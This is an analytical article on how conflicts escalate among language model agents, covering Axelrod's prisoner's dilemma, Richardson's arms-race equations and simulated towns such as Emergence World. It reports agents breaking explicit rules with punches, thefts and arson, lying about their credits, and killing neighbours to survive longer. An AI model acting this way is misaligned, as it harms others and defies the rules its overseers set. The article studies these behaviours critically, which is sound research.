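# How small conflicts escalate among language model agents, and what stops them

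## What is an escalation cascade, and why might one hostile act start one?

An escalation cascade is a series of hostile acts in which each act causes more, so that a small incident leads to harm far out of proportion to it. The idea comes from the study of human feuds, strikes and arms races, and it now also matters for AI agents, which researchers place together in simulated towns, bargaining games and mock diplomatic crises. In these settings, one agent may steal from another, insult it or break a promise. The victim may retaliate, other agents may hear about it, and the victim may still have a record of the incident in its memory a week later. Violence has killed every agent in some groups, while other groups have carried on despite a great deal of it, and it is hard to predict the outcome from the first incident alone.

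### Agents, simulated towns and repeated games

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation and chooses an action, the program carries out the action, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems that combine several agents, divides the loop into observation, reasoning, action and reflection. Most agents also have a memory outside the model. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes a loop in which the program fetches stored items before the model reasons and saves the new experience afterwards, and in which memory affects behavior mainly by adding text to the prompt. So if one agent robs another on Monday, the theft can affect what the victim does on Thursday only if some trace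 of it appears in the text the model reads that day.

A generative-agent simulation is a simulated society of agents of this kind, with personas, memories and a wide choice of actions. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built Smallville, a town of 25 inhabitants that later work takes as its starting point. They described each inhabitant's occupation and some relationships in a paragraph of plain English. Each inhabitant kept a running record of its experiences, drew general conclusions from it and made daily plans. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the agents passed invitations around, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time.

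An insult can spread among agents the same way an invitation does, and researchers have since adapted the design to study conflict. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes a version in which agents can see one another's group membership and the experimenters privately add threats to what each agent perceives. The experimenters chose the model Mistral Small partly because it would express antagonism as well as cooperation, so their choice of model partly determined what could happen. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents at a time for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations. Agents could hug, punch, steal and commit arson, among other actions, but the rules forbade violence, theft and arson.

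Park and colleagues warn that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency. The same caution applies to "hostility", which here means conduct that an observer can log, such as a theft or a threat, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Much of the other evidence comes from far barer settings. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented in about 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (take the action that helps the group) or to defect (take the one that helps only oneself). Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives these payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first:

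| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. You earn more by defecting in either case, but if you both defect, you each earn $1 instead of the $3 you would each earn if you both cooperated.

Language model agents follow this logic. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs and on three other dilemmas. All six always defected when the players met only once, so a first defection doesn't have to come from ill will.

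When the same players meet repeatedly and can see what the other did, they can retaliate, which means answering an earlier hostile or selfish act with another. The prospect of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating, provided neither knows which round is the last. If they know, both will defect in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Cooperating in the round before then earns nothing either, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this, Tewolde and colleagues toss a weighted coin after each round to decide whether to play another. Experiments also differ in history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides. Where partners change from round to round, agents rely on reputation instead of direct experience. Reputation is what agents know or believe about another agent's past conduct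 towards others.

### A violent group need not be an escalating one

In one of the worlds that Akkil and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3 Flash drove all ten agents, and the running total of punches, thefts and arson climbed in nearly a straight line for 15 days. A straight line in a running total means a constant rate. There was plenty of violence every day, and about as much late in the run as early on. All ten agents survived. (The total counts a punch and a burnt building alike, so a drift from light offences to grave ones would not show in it.)

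Escalation is a rise in the severity or frequency of hostile acts between the same parties. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, describes a familiar sequence in which a party moves from requests to demands, then to angry statements, then to threats. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 typed disputes between human volunteers playing the buyer and the seller of a basketball jersey. In one that escalated this way, the buyer opened by asking for a refund, and the seller offered $50 and wanted an apology. A few messages later, the seller had accused the buyer of lying and threatened to make a bad review worse, the buyer had threatened to go to the Attorney General, and the seller walked away. Across the collection, 19% of disputes ended without agreement. The figure was 33% in the quarter of dialogues with the most self-reported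 frustration and 6% where participants reported the least, though participants may have reported frustration because they had just failed to settle.

In a cascade, each hostile act must also cause others, and rising numbers alone can't establish that. A food shortage could make every agent in a town more violent in the same week without any one theft provoking another. Statisticians address this problem with a model called a self-exciting process. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) explains that background events occur at their own rate, and each may trigger others, which may trigger more. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) reports that, in a model fitted to 9,410 shootings, each shooting triggered 0.13 more on average. At that rate, 100 background shootings would lead to 13 others, and those to one or two more, for a total of about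 15 triggered shootings. Contagion therefore accounted for a small part of the violence. The estimate probably misses slow revenge, because the triggered shootings fell within half an hour and 500 metres of the shooting before, and a reprisal a week later would look like a background event.

Collapse is the point at which a group stops functioning, through deaths, exhausted resources or the end of cooperation. It can follow a cascade but can also happen without one. In the study by Akkil and colleagues, ten agents running on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast quickly committed many crimes and were all dead within four days. Ten running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini committed hardly any crimes, acted without coordinating and never cast a vote, and they all died as well. The number of survivors alone therefore doesn't distinguish these two worlds. In a world with a mixture of models, crime rose fast and then plateaued,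 which Akkil and colleagues link to normative drift, a change in an agent's conduct towards that of the agents around it.

### How one mistake echoes

The clearest case of one hostile act causing another comes from Axelrod's computer tournament, in which experts submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

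Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes will cooperate forever. Noise is any mistaken or random action, or any misreading of what another party did. Suppose player A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | Player A | Player B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
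| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection from the round before, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4 they swap. The two players then take turns defecting, one each round, until the game ends. Each averages $2.50 a round instead of the $3 they would have earned if both had kept cooperating. Over the hundred rounds after the slip, each therefore loses $50, even though neither intended the first defection and both responded fairly.

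The echo neither dies out nor grows, because each defection causes one more of the same size. If both players keep following tit for tat, only another mistake can change the pattern. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both keep copying each other's defection and are stuck at $1 each. A player could also end the echo by deliberately letting one defection pass, though whether this helps over a long, noisy game is harder to say. Axelrod had expected that players should be slow to anger, but was surprised to conclude from the tournaments that a prompt response works better, because unanswered defections teach the other player that defecting is profitable. Prompt retaliation protects tit for tat from exploitation, but it also keeps the echo going.

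One reason the echo doesn't grow more severe is that players in the game can only defect or not, so they can't answer a defection with a worse one. In a simulated town, an agent can answer a theft with a punch and a punch with arson. Explaining that kind of escalation requires a different model.

### A conflict that grows

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair that made Richardson's name in the study of conflict, where x and y are the arms of two countries:

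dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each country builds up arms in response to the other's (the terms with k and l) and slackens because its own arms are tiring and expensive (α and β). The constants g and h stand for grievances that have nothing to do with arms. Smith notes that one can also read x and y psychologically, as hostility, and that reading carries over easily to agents. If time moves in steps, both sides are alike and the grievances are left out for the moment, the equations become simple arithmetic:

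x(next) = ρx + ky

y(next) = ρy + kx

Here ρ (rho) is the share of a side's own hostility that persists from one step to the next (1 − α in Richardson's terms), and k is how strongly a side reacts to the other's hostility. The values below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.4, and A commits one unit of hostility against a peaceful B. At the next step A still has 0.5 and B has reacted with 0.4, for a total of 0.9. One step later A has 0.41 and B has 0.40, for a total of 0.81. Adding the two equations shows that the joint total x + y is multiplied by ρ + k at every step. This multiplier is the growth factor, and a conflict grows if it is above one and fades if it is below one. With a factor of 0.9 the conflict fades slowly, and its total hostility over time is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten units. The definitions fit this case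 slightly awkwardly, because joint hostility falls at every step, so nothing has escalated, yet the total harm is ten times the size of the original incident.

| ρ | k | Growth factor | Joint hostility after 10 steps | Total over the whole conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

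Raising k from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the fading quarrel grow by 10% a step, so one unit of hostility becomes about 117 after 50 steps. With k still at 0.6, cutting ρ to 0.25 makes the conflict fade again. The last row shows tit for tat, in which an agent carries over none of its own hostility and returns all of the other's. Its growth factor is exactly one, which produces the echo shown in the table of rounds.

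Small differences in this factor matter most near the threshold. A factor of 0.8 leads to five units of harm in total for each initial unit, 0.9 leads to ten, and 0.99 leads to a hundred. Two groups of agents that respond to hostility in nearly the same way could therefore suffer very different amounts of harm.

The equations also show what some of the proposed remedies would have to do. Forgetting lowers ρ, because less hostility carries over from one day to the next. Forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after a wrong without first taking full retaliation, lowers k. Either would stop the growing conflict if it brought ρ + k below one. It can also be enough for only one side to change. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives Richardson's condition for stability as αβ > kl. In the stepwise version, this means the product of the two sides' reactions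 must stay below (1 − ρ)². With ρ at 0.5, the limit is 0.25. If one side keeps reacting at 0.6 and the other calms down to 0.4, the product is 0.24, just below the limit, and the conflict fades. Mediators, binding agreements and punishment fit the equations less neatly. An agreement might remove the occasion for a first offence without changing ρ or k. A punishment might deter its target, or it might be another hostile act that the target answers.

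Restoring the grievance terms explains how a group can be very violent without escalating. Suppose fresh disputes add one unit to the joint total at every step while the growth factor is 0.9. The total climbs to ten units and stays there, because the tenth that fades at each step then equals the one unit added. Forgiveness would lower that level, but the total would fall to zero only if the fresh disputes stopped.

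A negative grievance represents goodwill, which makes the size of the first act matter. If the growth factor is 1.1 and goodwill subtracts 0.1 units from the joint total at each step, an incident of 0.9 units shrinks to 0.89 and keeps shrinking, while one of 1.1 units grows to 1.11 and keeps growing. Richardson thought something similar had happened before 1914. According to the lecture notes, he estimated that the goodwill between the two European alliances could have offset at most £195 million of yearly defence spending. In 1909 they were spending £199 million. He also suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is really defensiveness. The model allows for this, because two contented parties with a high k can still end up in a race.

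The historical evidence is only suggestive. The combined budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose with the total along almost a straight line, as the equations predict, but that line is based on only four points. Smith adds that exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry, without any reaction to the rival, and that later studies found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, said that treating nations with such equations was a caricature, and included a term for submissiveness because arms can intimidate an opponent as well as provoke one. Elsewhere he said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

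For agents, it is best to measure the growth factor. Unlike historians, experimenters can run the same town again without the first theft, or with one side's replies toned down, and see how much of the later hostility disappears.

### Why fair retaliation ratchets upwards in people

Tit for tat stays level because each reply exactly matches the provocation, but people who try to match exactly tend to overshoot. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device. A motor first pushed on one volunteer's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. Each volunteer was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. Force rose in every pair, and the average increase over eight turns was 3.2 newtons, or 38% a turn.

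A second experiment, which tested 12 people one at a time, suggested the cause. When people felt a push on a finger of one hand and reproduced it with a finger of the other, they pressed too hard. When they reproduced it with a joystick that controlled the motor, they came much closer to the true force. Shergill and colleagues conclude that a force feels about half as strong to people when they produce it themselves, probably because the brain predicts the sensations of its own movements and subtracts part of them. Each volunteer therefore sincerely thought the other had pushed harder. In the equations, both sides aimed for k = 1 but delivered about 1.38.

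Any party that discounts the harm it does, relative to the harm it suffers, will answer a wrong with a bigger one while believing it has been even-handed. The finger-pressing experiment is limited evidence that this drives feuds, since it tested only six pairs on a simple physical task. The mechanism doesn't require touch, so it could also affect language model agents, but only experiments on them can settle whether they have this kind of bias.

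Pruitt describes the same process on the scale of a workplace. He calls it a conflict spiral, in which each side escalates in response to the other's most recent escalation and gives the other side a new grievance each time. Miners at a Kentucky coal mine held 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. The strikes continued, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed. Miners began to bring guns to work in their cars.

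Spirals that get out of control often involve what Pruitt calls one-sided vision, in which each party sees the other as the aggressor and believes it is only defending itself. This is easy to understand in the worked example, where A starts one unit more hostile than B, but the gap shrinks to 0.1 after one step and 0.01 after two, so almost immediately no one can tell from the parties' current conduct who began it.

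Pruitt also says that most escalation sequences subside fairly quickly. He gives no count, but his examples are teachers who strike and then settle, and couples who shout about money and then apologise. Escalations that last tend to change the parties. Trust breaks down, and the aim shifts from winning the point to punishing or destroying the opponent. In groups, hostility can become a norm that members enforce on each other, and leaders emerge who have an interest in keeping the fight going. The simple equations hold ρ and k fixed, but these changes raise both as the conflict goes on, so a quarrel that starts well below the threshold can cross it later. Something similar could happen in a simulated town, since the agents that Akkil and colleagues ran can store labels for their relationships with one another, including "rival".

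## What happened when agents lived together for two weeks?

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous AI systems for businesses, built the town with the "rival" labels to find out whether agents left unsupervised for weeks would follow a set of rules. Akkil and colleagues at the company ran five copies of the town from 29 March 2026. Each copy had ten agents with the same names, jobs, rules and starting money, and only the language model behind them differed. In four copies, all ten agents ran on one model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Running ten agents for two weeks is expensive, so the researchers used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

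Some of the jobs gave agents a reason to start conflicts even without a grievance. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to create conflict, and physical confrontation was one of the suggested methods. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, had to collect secrets and use them as leverage. Flora, the resource strategist, could spend its money on winning loyalty or destabilising rivals. But these instructions can't explain the violence in other worlds by themselves, because agents in the Claude world had the same instructions and committed no crimes.

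### Staying alive

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Agents could recharge only at home, and they had to pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent started with three credits. Every few days the agents presented their recent achievements to one another and voted on who deserved more credits. They could also give credits away or steal them.

An agent could also die by vote. Any agent could put a proposal to the Town Hall, and it passed if 70% of the agents supported it, so a proposer in a full town needed six others. A successful proposal could amend the constitution, move credits or permanently remove an agent.

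The researchers counted the use of three tools as crimes. The first let an agent punch another. The second took all of a victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim always knew who had done it. The third set a building on fire, which emptied it and kept everyone out for four hours. The rules forbade all three acts, although the tools' descriptions arguably included hints about when to use them. Agents died only from lack of energy or by vote, so a punch couldn't kill anyone directly. A theft could kill if it left the victim with nothing to recharge with, and a fire at an agent's home would presumably stop that agent from recharging until the building reopened.

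Agents also had to keep up their "influence". The instructions suggested getting proposals passed, writing good blog posts, or asserting dominance by punching and intimidating others, but also said that physical violence is criminal. This gave every agent a standing reason to assault others, regardless of what they had done to it, which corresponds to the grievance terms in Richardson's equations.

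Each agent had three kinds of memory. It could search a timestamped record of events kept by the program, and it wrote and reread a diary. It also had a list of relationships, which stored a label, a level of trust and recent dealings for each of the other agents. On every turn, the program copied this list into the model's prompt, with bad relationships under the heading "Tensions", so the agent was reminded of old quarrels without searching for them.

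### The first evening in the Grok world

Trouble in the Grok world began within hours. Akkil and colleagues publish five acts from the first evening as an example of escalating violence:

| Time | Agent | Act | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | Blackbox | punch | Anchor |
| 18:25 | Anchor | punch | Blackbox |
| 19:33 | Flora | threat | Anchor |
| 19:38 | Flora | theft of credits | Anchor |
| 19:38 | Anchor | threat | Flora |

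The theft came a little over an hour after the first punch, but the five acts look more like two short quarrels that both involved Anchor than like one chain. Only two of the acts were plainly responses to another. Anchor punched in response to Blackbox's punch, and made its threat in response to Flora's theft. Flora's complaint was about stagnant pitches and tax evaders, which is close to its job description (make idleness expensive) and has no visible connection with the punches.

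The conflict may also have started before the first punch. Blackbox said "Pay for that" while throwing it, and Anchor asked whether Blackbox was back for more, as if the two had already clashed. The replies did not clearly grow more severe, either. Anchor returned the punch but responded to the theft only with words. It did demand double the money back and threaten Flora with a town-wide bounty, which went beyond the original theft, much as the finger-pressing volunteers unintentionally pressed back harder than they had been pressed.

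By the end of the day, five agents had committed offences. Akkil and colleagues report that chains of punching, threatening and stealing continued until the last agent died.

### Kade retaliates

Kade, the risk researcher, ran on Claude in both the Claude world and the mixed one. In the Claude world, it took 1,826 actions and committed no offence. In the mixed world, its neighbour Flora ran on Gemini and carried out an arson campaign that grew from three buildings on Day 4 to twelve on Day 12. By Day 10, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade then threatened Flora, listing the fires and saying that it was still there, and stole from Flora twice. Kade committed no other offence in its 4,122 actions in that world.

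Kade's thefts are the clearest case in the study of one hostile act causing another, because Kade gave the fires as its reason and targeted Flora, the agent that had lit them. Anchor had retaliated within a minute, but Kade put up with several fires first and stopped retaliating after the second theft, even though Flora continued. It is hard to say whether the thefts made Flora worse. The twelve fires on Day 12 came after them, but the fires had already been increasing since Day 4.

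Akkil and colleagues give two totals for Flora's fires, 56 in their account of this episode and 28 in their table of offences by agent. Kade counted 27 by Day 10. If that count is correct, the twelve fires on Day 12 bring the total to at least 39, so 56 is probably closer to the true number.

### Violence and collapse came apart

The five worlds ended very differently. The crime counts below, from Akkil and colleagues on the company's website, cover punches, thefts and fires that succeeded. The last column is a much looser count by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read all 70,489 logged actions and flagged anything that looked like an offence, including lies, failed attempts and notes that merely mentioned a crime.

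| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Flagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 600 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 23 |

One peaceful world survived and another died out, and the same was true of the violent worlds. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they neglected their own survival.

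By the company's count, the Gemini and Grok worlds each had about 46 crimes a day, with 683 over 15 days in the Gemini world and 183 over four days in the Grok world. Yet the Gemini world lost no agents, while the Grok world lost all of them.

In the Claude world, Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while holding some. No punch or theft followed. But the agents who received these messages may never have learned that the claims were false, so this is little evidence of how Claude agents respond to provocation.

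### Did violence kill the Grok agents?

Crime may have killed the Grok agents, but the study doesn't show that it did. None of the published figures gives a cause of death for any Grok agent, and there are several reasons to doubt that crime was the cause. Most crimes in that world were assaults and arson, whereas theft most directly threatens a victim's energy supply. In the GPT-5-mini world, neglect alone killed ten agents within a week. One Grok agent, Mira, told the others that it was dying and needed a credit, but it held about 15 credits and never recharged. Akkil and colleagues rightly list this as a deception, but an agent that doesn't recharge will also die eventually, even if its neighbours are peaceful.

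However, the violence in the Grok world came very early. By 1 April the classifier had flagged 315 actions there, against 131 in the Gemini world. An agent that starts with three credits is probably less likely to survive a robbery in its first two days, before it has earned anything, than in its second week. Fighting also takes time away from earning and recharging. To settle the question, we would need to know how many credits each agent had when it died and who had robbed it.

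Even the date of the collapse is slightly unclear. Akkil and colleagues say that the Grok agents died within four days, but their daily tally for that world has entries on six dates, from 29 March to 3 April. The two accounts nearly agree if the last agents died early on the morning of 3 April, a date with only 15 flagged actions. The first published punch came in the evening, within hours of the start, so that morning would be a little more than four days later.

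### Did the violence grow?

The simplest sign of a cascade would be a daily count that keeps rising. The classifier's tally allows a rough check, since Akkil and colleagues publish it day by day. These are the average numbers of flagged actions per day:

| Dates | Grok | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March to 1 April | 79 | 33 | 12 |
| 2 to 5 April | 50 (two dates only) | 41 | 28 |
| 6 to 9 April | – | 89 | 74 |
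| 10 to 12 April | – | 61 | 48 |
| 13 to 14 April | – | 92 | 1.5 |

In the Grok world, the four full days between the first and last dates had 93, 100, 71 and 84 flagged actions, which shows no upward trend. If agents were already dying during those days, the survivors were becoming more violent, but we would need the dates of death to know.

The Gemini world is harder to interpret. Its count of successful crimes rose at a nearly steady rate, but the looser tally in the table suggests that the rate about doubled around 6 April and then fluctuated without a clear trend. Compound growth of 7 or 8% a day would fit that tally roughly as well as a single jump. Some of the increase may not reflect new crimes, because the classifier counts mentions, and after a week of arson agents have more of it to mention in their notes. The company's website describes repeated late escalation in this world,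 but a steady rate with some noise explains the figures about as well.

A steady rate of hostility can still include frequent retaliation. In the worked example with fresh disputes and a growth factor of 0.9, hostility settles at ten units a step, and nine of those ten are carried over from earlier hostility or provoked by it. The Gemini world could have worked this way, or its agents could have punched one another for influence every day with hardly any revenge. Both would produce the same curve, so telling them apart would require a record of which acts were retaliation for earlier ones.

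Akkil and colleagues also think that the first week may be enough to predict how a world will end. Their own tally suggests that the first two days are not. By the end of 30 March, the classifier had flagged 29 actions in the Gemini world and 23 in the mixed one. All ten agents in the Gemini world survived to the end, while seven in the mixed world died.

### Why the mixed world went quiet

The mixed world is the best candidate for a conflict that grew. Its daily count rose from 17 on 1 April to 47 on 6 April, or by about 23% a day, and reached 162 on 8 April. In the breakdown by agent, two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of 237 offences. All the others together committed 21, including Kade's three. Retaliation by victims can therefore have done little to drive the rise, unless Flora and Mira were mostly attacking each other. The breakdown can't rule that out because it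 doesn't list victims, but it suggests that the two agents increasingly attacked others who mostly didn't retaliate.

Akkil and colleagues mention two possible explanations for why the behaviour then stopped. It may have run its course, or the population may have developed some restraint of its own. A simpler explanation is that the violent agents had died. That would fit the account on the company's website, according to which crime levelled off after 8 April, "when 7 of the agents died". Desmarais repeats this account in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. But the seven agents may not all have died that day, and the explanation depends on when Flora and Mira died.

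The evidence for that is patchy. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, a newsletter article for investors that gets the mix of models wrong, says three agents died on Day 4, when a change in economic policy left them without energy. Those deaths did not calm the town, since the count kept rising for a week. The article also lists Flora and Mira among the dead and places Mira's death near the end. Mira died by vote, and Akkil and colleagues report that it cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

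Flora was still setting fires on Day 12. If 29 March was Day 1, that was 9 April, a day after the supposed plateau began. The classifier's daily count of flagged actions was not low until 13 April, when it fell from 34 to one.

On Day 12 the Claude agent Lovely, the town's "community anchor", published a statistical study of its neighbours with a sample of five and built a five-column monument to the dead. That would fit a town with five agents alive and five dead. If so, only two more died afterwards, most likely Flora and Mira. This is guesswork from fragments, but it fits the sudden silence on 13 April better than a gradual growth of restraint does. The survivors almost certainly included Kade and Lovely, who didn't need to become peaceful because they had committed only three offences between them in the whole run.

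### Normative drift

Akkil and colleagues draw their main safety lesson from how the same models behaved when they lived with different agents. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were offences.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the pattern normative drift and see it working in both directions. Grok agents became ten times less likely to offend when most of their neighbours were peaceful. Claude agents committed no offences when they lived only with each other, but began to offend when they lived among violent agents. The company goes further on its website, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

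The upward drift is based on only a few offences. For GPT-5-mini, it comes from five offences in the mixed world and two crimes in its own. For Claude, it comes from Kade's three acts on Day 10, since Lovely committed none. An agent that offended at Kade's rate would still have about a one in four chance of committing no offences in 1,826 actions, so Kade's clean record in the Claude world is weak evidence of a difference by itself. The evidence is stronger because the other nine agents in that world also committed no offences.

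Even if the difference is real, "drift" may be the wrong word for it. An agent that had picked up the habits of a violent town would presumably rob or threaten bystanders too, but Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its house. Nobody burned a house in the Claude world, so its agents never showed how they would respond. Kade might have been equally ready to retaliate in both worlds but seriously provoked in only one. That would still be worrying for anyone who tests a model only among copies of itself, but it is a different problem from learning bad norms and would probably need a different remedy.

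The fall in Grok's rate is much larger and is based on more data, ten offences in 2,277 actions. Peaceful neighbours may well have calmed Grok, and they could have done so by not retaliating, without changing any norms. In Richardson's model, escalation depends on how strongly both sides react, so an agent that reacts strongly gets into fewer long fights when its neighbours react weakly.

The Grok agents' jobs also differed between the two worlds, which complicates the comparison. The figure for the Grok world covers all ten jobs, while the three Grok agents in the mixed world were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Anchor and Flora, who were prominent on the first evening in the Grok world, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues argue that the rates depend on the model and not the job, citing the risk researcher, which offended in 3.6%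 of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. That is fair evidence that the model matters, but neither the model nor the job description would have predicted the results for the three Gemini agents in the mixed world. They committed 114, 102 and 3 offences, and the one with three was Anchor, whose job was to provoke conflict.

### One run of each world

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say that the broad outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied by an amount they don't report. They publish only one representative run of each world. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Grok worlds tend to collapse and Claude worlds don't, but much less safe to draw conclusions from the difference between 5.3% and 4.2%, or from anything a single agent did on a single day. The researchers make no causal claims about the models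 themselves.

The crime counts are also inconsistent. For the mixed world, the website lists 352 crimes, but the breakdown by agent gives 237. The gap is especially odd because the smaller count seems to include threats (Kade's total reaches three only if its threat is counted), while the larger one should not. Stansberry Research reports 65 fires and "more than 50" thefts and assaults, which matches neither count. Other press reports mostly repeat the company's figures, with small differences such as 180 Grok crimes in Angelo's headline and 183 in the article itself.

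The full action logs, which record every tool call, would clear up most of this. Akkil and colleagues promise to release them on the project's GitHub page.

A second season began on 29 June. According to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with Emergence AI's chief executive, it kept the ten characters and their jobs, brought in models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and added staged shocks. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a Chinese news report from September, describes the results from seven worlds over 16 days. In one scenario, the agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to kill one of the group, so an agent can be killed without any assault, theft or arson. The second season both changed the models and added the shocks, so it can't serve as a repeat of the first.

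## What makes agents turn hostile, and does the hostility then grow?

In the town that Akkil and colleagues built, agents had several reasons to fight at once, including scarce credits, provocative jobs and influence they could win by punching people. The choice of model clearly mattered too, but it is hard to say what started any particular quarrel. Other researchers have built simpler worlds around a single pressure, such as hunger, fear of a rival group or a nuclear crisis. Their results are clearer about first strikes than about what follows, because few of these researchers report who retaliated against whom.

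### Two hungry agents

Sugarscape is a computer model from the 1990s in which simulated creatures gather food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a similar world. An agent uses one unit of energy per step when it stays still and two when it moves, and it dies when its energy runs out. Agents can share energy with their neighbours, or kill them and take what they have. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

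In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent would roughly double that time, but the killer would still starve.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Same, when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
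| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The last column gives the results without the sentence about a game.)

Masumori and Ikegami's table doesn't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials, and GPT-4o's 83% would mean five attacks.

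In the game condition, which added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, compared with five of six without it. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the aggression without that sentence therefore reflected a genuine survival instinct and not strategic play. Sensitivity to how the prompt describes the situation would explain the result at least as well, and with only six trials per condition, some of the difference could be luck. Either way, hunger alone didn't determine what the agents did, since they were equally hungry in both conditions.

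Hostility had little chance to grow in these trials, because the rules made attacks lethal and there was no third agent to avenge the victim. One agent did write that it was attacking because the other had already attacked it, adding "No hard feelings." This means either some attacks failed or that agent misread its situation.

The researchers also ran larger worlds with food, up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared a great deal and attacked occasionally, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less. Other agents could witness a killing, but the published counts don't link one attack to another. Agents kept their notes for only three steps, so an agent had to write a grudge down again to hold it longer.

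### Attacking a neighbour before it attacks

Agents may also attack because of what they expect from a neighbour. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini to simulate small bands of hunter-gatherers. Each band started with eight agents, two of each type, prompted to be selfish, devoted to their kin, kind to those who were kind in return, or kind to everyone. Agents could gather plants, hunt, share, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parents' character. In most runs, every agent could see the others' types.

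Killings were rare, and Zhou and colleagues report them only in the four runs where food was scarce. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that such a neighbour would never help them or share food and was therefore a deadly competitor. Agents devoted to their kin also struck selfish agents first.

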